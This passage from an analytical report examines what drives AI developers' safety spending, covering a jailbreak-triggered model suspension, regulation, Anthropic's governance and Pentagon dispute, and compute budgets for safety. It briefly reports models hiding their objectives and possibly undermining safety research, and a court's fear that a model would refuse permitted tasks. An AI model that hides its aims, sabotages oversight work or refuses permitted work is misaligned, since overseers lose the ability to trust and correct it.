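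Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 point out flaws in software. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US and British governments and outside firms. It argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and that nobody could release a new model under the government's standard.

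Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, but Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, reported that dozens of security executives had signed a letter describing the ability as a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. Media reports traced the discovery to researchers at Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and sells competing models.

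The government allowed both models back on 1 July. By October, the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* was calling the government's approach licensing in practice. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The episode shows that a government can make a developer act within hours. Whether that power gives developers a reason to invest in safety depends on how predictably the government uses it. Suppose a forced withdrawal would cost a developer $500 million. If better safeguards cut the chance of a withdrawal order from 10% to 2%, they are worth $40 million to the developer. If officials might act on any small jailbreak, the same safeguards might cut the chance only from 10% to 9%, which makes them worth $5 million. The developer may then get more for its money by lobbying.

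One cloud-computing analyst told Roytburg that such orders could have a "chilling effect" on research, because a competitor such as OpenAI might hesitate before its next release. That hesitation is a benefit if the model is dangerous. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

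### The objection that rules produce box-ticking

Critics of regulation argue that companies will respond with box-ticking, a form of the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. *Working Law* (2016), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, documents this in American employers' responses to laws against discrimination. The laws were vague about what compliance meant, so employers created equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Judges came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, even at companies where little had changed.

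Deng and colleagues think something similar may already be happening with AI, and call it "symbolic compliance". Practitioners in several studies complained about rules that added paperwork without reducing harm. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that a legal minimum can become a maximum, because a company that has met it gains nothing by doing more.

Vague law doesn't always have this effect. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers in the United States and four European countries for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They found the most developed privacy programmes in the United States and Germany, where the rules were comparatively open-ended. Companies there couldn't be sure that a completed form would protect them from an active regulator or a hostile press, so they gave their privacy officers real influence. In Edelman's cases, the forms did protect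 employers because judges accepted them. The effect seems to depend on whether somebody outside the company checks more than the paperwork.

A regulator can also ask for evidence that is harder to fake. The invented home insurer could meet a requirement for a risk assessment by filling in a template in an afternoon. To report each month how many of its agent's decisions human adjusters reversed, it would have to keep records, and a rising number would prompt questions. The insurer could still game this measure by discouraging adjusters from reversing decisions, so the regulator would need to re-examine a sample of claims itself. That costs public money, and Tsoy's favourable results for regulation assume perfect enforcement.

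Box-ticking is therefore a good argument against rules that are easy to satisfy, but a weaker one against having any rules, since companies that would only tick boxes under a rule are unlikely to do more without one.

### Proposals to limit the pace

In autumn 2026, the heads of several leading developers asked for rules on their own companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build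 the next one.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If developers can't agree on what to measure, they can't check whether others are keeping to the limit.

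The race argument predicts such requests, because companies that would all gain from slowing down need a rule that binds their rivals. But companies also ask for rules to keep competitors out. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. If compliance costs $100 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.5% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $200 million spends 50%.

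The details of a proposal can help distinguish the two motives. Amodei's waiting period would apply mainly to companies that already have the strongest models, so a company trying to shut out start-ups would be unlikely to start with it. But if every leading developer has to wait, the leader is less likely to be overtaken. Exempting small developers would address much of the concern about regulatory capture, and would add little risk to the public as long as their models were less dangerous.

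On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Subscribers do lose something if companies agree to improve their products more slowly. But to win, they will need to prove that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives aren't enough.

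Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Good intentions would be a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The court replied that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that an industry can't exempt itself by arguing that competition is unsafe. But American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation. Developers who believe the race is dangerous are therefore on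 much safer legal ground when they lobby for a law like Amodei's than when they agree on limits among themselves, as Altman and Brockman suggest.

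## The case that conviction drives safety work at AI developers

Executives who ask for a law that would slow their own companies may simply believe AI is dangerous. On this view, the founders and staff of some AI developers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and would fund safety work even if it lost money. The best evidence would be a cost that a company accepted without expecting to earn it back, since a company that expects safety work to be profitable will do it whatever its leaders believe.

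Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, though personal conflicts also played a part (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). The company had a safety team before it had a product. In October 2026 it published a prospectus, the document a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public, and on 19 November it listed on Nasdaq.

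### Who controls Anthropic

Directors of an ordinary company can find it hard to turn down money. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they thought he was the wrong owner (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026).

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

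Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, but doesn't fix how much weight each gets. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance, so someone harmed by an AI system could not. Directors can therefore act on conviction at the shareholders' expense, but the law rarely forces them to.

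Control of the company depends on its classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few limited matters |
| A | Ordinary investors | One vote per share |
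| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. The Trust appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Outside investors therefore can't vote out managers who delay a profitable model. But founders often keep control for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and few people see his control as evidence that he is concerned about AI.

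The Trust can also be dissolved if all seven co-founders agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees in a dispute, such as one over whether to hold back a model for more tests. Mowshowitz (2026) also concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He adds that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

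Founders and employees now have a great deal to lose. Each co-founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and the 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Keeping that promise would be a large sacrifice, but the promise doesn't show that they would accept a lower share price for the sake of safety, because founders who plan to give shares away have a charitable reason to want them to be worth more.

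### The warnings in the prospectus

Anthropic's 335-page filing has 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). In its risk factors, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

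Some of the warnings concern the safety work itself. Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and carry out some of its safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could undermine that research. The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how safe they are. The company also depends on having leading models, so their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, expects investor pressure to increase this tension.

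The length of Anthropic's list of risks is weak evidence of conviction. The legal reasons for listing risks are even stronger when a US company first sells shares to the public, because buyers can sue over an important omission even if nobody meant to mislead them. In Mills's comparison, Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, but those of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not generally seen as a danger to humanity, run to 50,400.

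*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. The company still expects to keep speaking out and backing political groups. A company that cared only about profit would have a reason to keep quiet, unless it expected the rules it supports to hurt its rivals more.

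Mowshowitz reads the prospectus very differently. He argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of controlling AI as routine engineering, and plays down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about risks to anyone but investors, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. That gap reflects securities law, which exists to protect investors, more than it reflects what Anthropic's leaders believe.

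Other critics see the warnings as marketing. Warning that a product could threaten humanity implies that it is powerful, and customers who believe the warning may prefer to buy from the most careful supplier. Ortutay writes that the combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

This criticism is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's. If talk of danger helped to sell the shares, Anthropic had no reason to play down the danger in the document used to sell them. Both critics could be right if such talk attracts business customers and recruits but worries investors.

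### The refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of Anthropic accepting a large cost. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that US defence and intelligence agencies used its Claude models extensively, including for intelligence analysis, so the company was not refusing military work in general. But its contracts ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

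In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require that AI suppliers allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and on 26 February the company refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites a later court opinion. DW reported that Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" agree, and that a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance.

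Anthropic immediately lost a $200 million contract, Tom's Hardware reported. That is about 1% of the company's third-quarter revenue, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion. But the Pentagon had also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in March it did so. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic was suing over the designation at the time, so it had a reason to give a high figure.

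The refusal also brought in customers. Within days, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Anthropic hasn't published how much revenue this produced. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so replacing $2 billion of lost annual revenue would take more than 8 million new subscribers. Business customers who admired the refusal could have made up some of the difference.

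AP's *Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal hours after the government punished Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal also contained limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two companies faced similar commercial incentives, so the contrast suggests that profit alone doesn't explain Anthropic's refusal, though they may have disagreed about how well the limits in OpenAI's deal would work.

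Anthropic's choice still has other possible explanations. It may not have believed the threat, which Amodei called contradictory because the Pentagon described Claude as both a security risk and essential to national security. It may have feared an accident, since it argued that AI wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Even if the refusal came from conviction, much of that conviction concerned civil liberties, and someone can oppose mass surveillance without believing that AI might escape human control.

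The litigation is unresolved. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its views. She struck down one designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

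The judges disagreed about how far Anthropic would go for its principles. Lin found no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model. The appeals majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. Anthropic's reputation for conviction hurt its business with the Pentagon. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

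### Pressure from employees

A company may also do safety work because its staff insist on it, whatever its owners think. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Many of them presumably owned shares that would lose value if the government did what they asked, although signing a letter takes little effort and the signatories were a small part of the industry's workforce. Amodei called for a slowdown himself less than two months later, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letter influenced him.

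Resigning is a greater sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September, warning that the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. On the day of the share listing, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction.

Coxon's departure is good evidence of his own conviction, but it counts against the company's. It removed a critic from the staff, and if the most worried employees keep leaving, those who remain will put less pressure on management. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to cause a fatal catastrophe.

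Staff who care about safety also give an employer a financial reason to provide it. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Vanessa Burbano ran experiments in two online labour markets and found that people asked for less pay after learning about an employer's socially responsible practices. If 1,000 researchers each accepted $200,000 a year less to work for a developer they considered careful, the developer would save $200 million a year. It would gain by spending anything less than that on whatever convinced them it was careful, even if its owners thought the danger was imaginary.

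Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has an advantage in recruiting engineers. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one. Safety may be part of the reason, but Anthropic was also a younger company whose shares were rising quickly. A survey asking people who had received offers from several developers how much extra pay would have changed their decision could help separate these explanations.

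### OpenAI's mission and its employees

OpenAI has a similar structure. It began as a charity in 2015, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation now appoints the board of its business, which is a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's directors are under a stricter duty than Anthropic's when they decide on safety and security. Under commitments that OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, they must consider only the mission in those decisions, whereas Anthropic's directors must balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests.

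One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) nevertheless expects OpenAI to ask for changes to the agreement if its structure gets in the way of listing shares at a good price. Altman said in September that OpenAI had delayed its plans to list.

OpenAI's history also shows how employees can defeat a board set up to protect a mission. In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. The employees may have acted from loyalty or because they thought the board had behaved badly. But many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Anthropic's employees have far more money at stake, which makes Tallarita's concern about the Trust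 a practical one.

### When safety also sells

The more profitable safety work is, the less it reveals about a company's motives. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to act from conviction or only for profit. Assume also that a developer with conviction would refuse a contract like the Pentagon's nine times in ten, and a profit-seeking one three times in ten. After a refusal, the probability of conviction rises from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If rewards from customers and recruits would lead the profit-seeking developer to refuse six times in ten, the probability rises only to 60%.

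An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. If the plan works, even developers without conviction will invest in safety, and outsiders will find it harder to tell which ones have conviction.

People who sincerely believe AI is dangerous can still disagree about how a developer should behave. Amodei argues that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Someone who believes this can race to stay ahead with a clear conscience. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models help build their successors, which is close to what the November protesters wanted banned. Coxon and Amodei both consider the technology dangerous, but they disagree about whether a careful company should be building it.

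At the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make AI systems safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure. Anthropic would give much stronger evidence of conviction if it accepted a long delay while its rivals kept releasing models. If it held back a finished model for two months and its shares fell by 5%, its employees would lose about $11.6 billion in total, or $2.2 million each on average. The founders would probably need those employees' support to dissolve the Trust.

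## How the programmes are funded

Companies rarely hold back a finished model, but those with a safety programme decide every year how much to spend on it. These budgets can help test the five explanations, because each implies a different pattern of spending.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Expected pattern of spending |
|---|---|
| Higher returns | A fairly steady share of AI spending, growing only where the programme seems to pay |
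| Fear of losses | A jump after an incident, mostly for monitoring, access limits and security |
| Reputation | Money for things outsiders can see, such as published principles, often from a public relations budget |
| Outside rules | A jump before a legal deadline, mostly for documentation and legal advice |
| Conviction | Funding that survives bad years, including for work that no customer sees |

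Different motives can lead to the same funding decision. OpenAI's transfer of staff to safety work after the Hugging Face break-in, for example, could reflect fear, concern for its reputation or the prospect of new laws. What a company funds in a bad year is better evidence of its motives, because a company that cares only about profit will then cut whatever doesn't pay. But a programme can also survive a bad year only because the law requires it.

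### What deployers spend

Companies in the 2025 survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value spent 7% of their AI budgets on AI ethics in 2024, more than the 4.3% projected in an earlier IBM survey. The projection for 2025 also rose, from 5.2% to 8.6%, and executives planned to double the share between 2023 and 2026.

Ethics spending has therefore grown faster than AI spending, which doesn't fit the prediction of a steady share. IBM suggests that early results persuaded companies to spend more, which would still support the argument about returns. But the EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and companies preparing for it would also have spent more than they had planned. The two figures for 2024 also come from different surveys, so some of the gap may be due to differences in who answered.

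A shortfall in total AI spending can't explain much of the share's rise from 4.3% to 7%, since spending would have had to come in 39% below plan to cause that rise on its own.

BCG found that companies were planning to spend an average of 1.7% of revenue on AI in 2026. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is $170 million. If 7% of that goes on ethics, the programme gets about $12 million, or 0.12% of revenue. At $200,000 per employee, this would pay for about 60 people and leave nothing for software or consultants.

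The $12 million is only a rough estimate because it combines data from two surveys and two years. With BCG's 2025 figure for AI spending, about 0.8% of revenue, the same calculation gives $5.6 million. With the 2026 budget and IBM's 8.6% share, it gives $14.6 million.

In IBM's survey, 60% of executives called a lack of financial resources a key obstacle. More struggled to find skilled staff (67%) or to train people at scale (65%), and a bigger budget solves those problems only slowly. IBM describes a vicious circle in which companies can't justify spending on ethics because they haven't shown its value, and can't show its value because they haven't spent enough. This suggests that many finance directors treat the programme as an investment like any other, since a company acting from conviction wouldn't need that proof first.

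### What the budgets leave out

IBM's definition of AI ethics covers privacy, fairness, robustness and misuse of technology, but also inclusion and environmental sustainability, so some of the $12 million may have little to do with safety. But an executive estimating ethics spending might leave out any money the security department spends on monitoring agents and limiting their access.

Suppose the hypothetical home insurer spends $2 million a year on AI, including $100,000 on fairness tests and staff training and $100,000 on access limits and monitoring. If the executive who answers IBM's survey counts only the tests and training, the insurer reports 5% of its AI spending as ethics spending and falls into the bottom quartile. If she also counts the access limits and monitoring, it reports 10% and falls into the top quartile.

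There seems to be no comparable independent figure for AI security. The nearest benchmark is a 2025 survey of security chiefs by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, which found that security in general took about 11% of IT spending. At that rate, the company with the $170 million AI budget would spend about $19 million on AI security, more than on ethics.

The true figure could be much lower, because existing security tools cover part of the work. For example, the system that controls what employees can open may also control what AI agents can open. The figure could also be higher, since agents create new risks. Companies may not know the figure themselves if they don't record how much of their security budget protects AI.

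### Who holds the budget

The person responsible for a programme doesn't always control its budget, and companies often differ in who is responsible for AI ethics. According to the IBM Institute for Business Value, AI ethics boards have the main responsibility at 19% of organisations, boards of directors at 16%, and risk and compliance departments at 13%. A growing number of companies have a chief AI officer who could take on the job. Quinn reports in *How Are Tech Execs Investing in AI in 2026?* that more than 38% of 110 large US companies surveyed had one.

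What a programme covers depends partly on which department funds it. A legal department will tend to pay for records it can show a regulator. A security department will often pay for defences against attackers, but may never ask whether an agent underpays customers in poorer neighbourhoods. Product teams know their own systems best, but their managers usually want to launch on time.

Suppose the insurer's claims department expects its agent to save $40,000 a week. A fairness test would cost $60,000 and delay the launch by three weeks, costing the department $180,000 in total. The test would reduce the insurer's expected fines and lost business by $300,000, so the insurer as a whole would gain $120,000. But if only a fifth of the avoided losses, $60,000, would have come out of the claims department's budget, the department is $120,000 better off skipping the test. The rest of the company bears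 the other losses, much as outsiders do in an externality.

Even if a central safety office paid for the test, the claims department would resist it, because the department would lose $120,000 from the delay and gain only $60,000. The insurer also has to give the central office the power to delay the launch, or make the claims department pay the fines its agent causes.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers who promote AI ethics and found this sort of conflict. The workers struggled to get priority for their work in companies organised around product launches, and to express their results in the metrics those companies rewarded. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on.

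Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies shows that many practitioners still lack the expertise, training and organisational support to do responsible AI work well, even though the field has grown.

Start-ups have less to spend than large technology companies. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), Aspen Hopkins and Serena Booth interviewed 17 people at smaller and less wealthy organisations. The interviewees described working with limited resources and no in-house research team, at companies that might not survive a failed product. A founder with six months of cash left may care as much about safety as an executive at Google but be unable to hire anyone to work on it.

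Some companies split the work between a central team and their business or product teams. At the investment firm Fidelity, each business line has its own team for developing AI uses and managing suppliers, and a central AI office takes part at every step, from choosing a supplier to evaluating the model. The software company SAS has a central Data Ethics Practice that advises its own product teams and also helps customers govern their AI. A team with paying customers can point to revenue when the finance department asks what it contributes.

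### What happened in a bad year

When technology companies cut tens of thousands of jobs in late 2022 and 2023, several cut or broke up their responsible AI teams. Twitter dismissed most of its machine learning ethics team within days of Elon Musk's takeover. Microsoft had already reduced its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven, and in March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that the company had eliminated it. Later that year, Meta broke up its responsible AI team and moved most of the members to work on generative AI.

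These cuts are evidence against conviction as the main motive at those companies, but they don't show that total spending fell. Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people doing such work across its product teams. Meta also moved some staff rather than dismissing them all. Moving safety staff into product teams can put them closer to important decisions, but it also puts them under managers who have launch dates to meet.

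Money was only one reason for the cuts. At the time, Microsoft was racing to add OpenAI's models to its products, and former members of the team told Platformer that executives wanted to move quickly.

### Safety's share of computing power

Safety researchers need computing power, or compute, to train and test models, and an AI developer can hire excellent researchers without giving them enough time on the specialised chips that provide it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's prospectus, that the company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion it had spent a year earlier.

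At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on things other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. That share covers free users, the company's own use of its models, research and model development. Some of it was safety work, but the accounts don't show how much. Epoch AI, a research group, separates research compute from other compute in its breakdown of three AI developers' spending, but it has no category for safety.

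In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used 6% of its AI research compute in a period that July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the period as 13–20 July. No other leading developer appears to have published a comparable figure.

Safety research's 6% is a share of research compute, not of all compute. If research took half to three quarters of the total, safety research took 3% to 4.5% of it. At the second quarter's spending rate, that would be roughly $170 million to $250 million every three months.

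Anthropic calls the estimate conservative. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, the company left out work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers, which check for dangerous requests and answers. Safety research also generally needs less compute than training a leading model, so 6% of the compute could support much more than 6% of the researchers.

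Anthropic's 6% covers only compute, while the 7% that the average company in IBM's survey spent covers staff, training and consultants, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic cares less about safety. A more relevant benchmark is the share that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues recommended in *Science* in 2024, which was at least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, although the recommendation applies to whole budgets.

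A single week in July also can't show a trend, and this one was unusual for the industry because Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on the 16th. Gan adds that the estimate relies on best-effort labels, since Anthropic plans its compute as one pool rather than separately for each kind of work.

Safety can also cost a developer money that does not appear in its safety budget. Anthropic's prospectus says it has delayed releases and initially limited who could use new models so that its safety measures could keep up. If a model would earn $100 million a week, a three-week delay would cost up to $300 million in revenue, more than the company's estimated quarterly spending on compute for safety research.

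### What more safety compute would displace

Chips that run a safety experiment can't serve customers or train a stronger model at the same time. Gan points out that customers have usually wanted more compute than Anthropic could supply, yet the company keeps much of its compute for research. It apparently values that research above the revenue it could earn by selling that compute. When safety work takes compute from research, the company therefore loses more than those sales, partly because it might fall behind its rivals.

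Gan built a model of whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research, meaning work that makes models stronger. The developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Half of its progress on safety needs no dedicated compute, since staff also learn by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, *s*. Compared with a 5% share, the speed of learning is

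½ + ½ × √(*s*/5%)

Doubling the share of chips used for safety from 5% to 10% makes learning only about 21% faster, and raising it to 14.8% makes learning 36% faster than at 5%. The first extra chips help most, so a developer with a very small safety share misses progress that a few more chips would bring.

Taking the extra compute from customers reduces their service for a while, but stronger models still arrive on time. Taking it from capability research delays those models, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait. In Gan's main example, taking it from customers does less harm if they can use more than about 64% of all compute once the push for stronger models is over, because they would then lose a lot from a delay.

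When capability research takes more than about 64% of a company's compute, it is a better source of extra safety compute than customer use, however much compute customers could use, because each percentage point taken from research causes so little delay. Anthropic's figure of at least 73% is above that level, so Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. This conclusion is uncertain because the 73% includes compute used to serve free users, so Anthropic's true research share could be below 64%.

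The timing of safety spending matters a great deal. The main example assumes a 75% chance of people losing control of AI if development continues at full speed. A constant safety share of 14.8%, paid for by customers, lowers this to about 58%. Spending more of the safety compute early, at the same cost to customers, lowers it to 51%, because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, the early plan lowers it to about 14%. These starting risks are assumptions, but the advantage of acting early doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A developer that increases safety funding only after an incident, as the explanation from fear predicts, would miss much of that advantage.

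### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety research in July 2023. It pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the new "superalignment" team.

Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI's defenders could reply that the four years weren't over and that other teams also worked on safety. Without published figures, outsiders couldn't check either account.

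OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, so the pledge would have shrunk as a share of the company's total compute even if the company had kept it. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, later put the company's computing capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity. The share would be higher if "secured" included chips ordered but not yet received.

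Sutskever and Leike very probably believed in the work, and the executives who approved the pledge may have too. But a company gains goodwill as soon as it announces a pledge, and then has to keep it for several years while product teams ask for the same chips. A company could make such a pledge harder to break by giving the safety team its own chips, or by publishing every quarter how much compute the team had received.

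### Shared funds

Developers also pay for some safety research together. Suppose a study costs $10 million and would be worth $4 million to each of four developers. None would fund it alone, but if each pays $2.5 million, each gains $1.5 million. Each would gain even more if the other three paid for it, so shared funds tend to stay small.

The main example is the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The fund began with just over $10 million for independent researchers, some of it from philanthropists. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone spent $10 million on compute about every four hours. The companies were much smaller in 2023, but even then the sum was tiny compared with their budgets.

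Governments can organise a shared fund too. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million and backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS offered computing credits, which are often more useful to academics than a small grant because few universities can afford large experiments.

The chipmaker Nvidia has started the Open Secure AI Alliance to work on AI safety and security. Members of such an alliance may contribute software or staff time instead of money, so the number of members is a poor guide to how much they spend. Much of the world's AI runs on Nvidia's chips, so the company would benefit if customers felt safer about using more AI.

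Public commitments often don't specify amounts. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to monitor their models, with independent auditors and oversight by a board committee. Gan notes that the accord doesn't set aside any compute for safety research.

### Disclosure that would separate the motives

Anthropic argues that outsiders could check compute more easily than most other parts of AI research, calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also says it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures.

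The most detailed proposal for regular disclosure comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each developer would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and what code or data it used. The developer would then sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The main categories are:

- serving customers
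- classifiers that check for misuse
- research that makes models more capable
- other research
- idle chips

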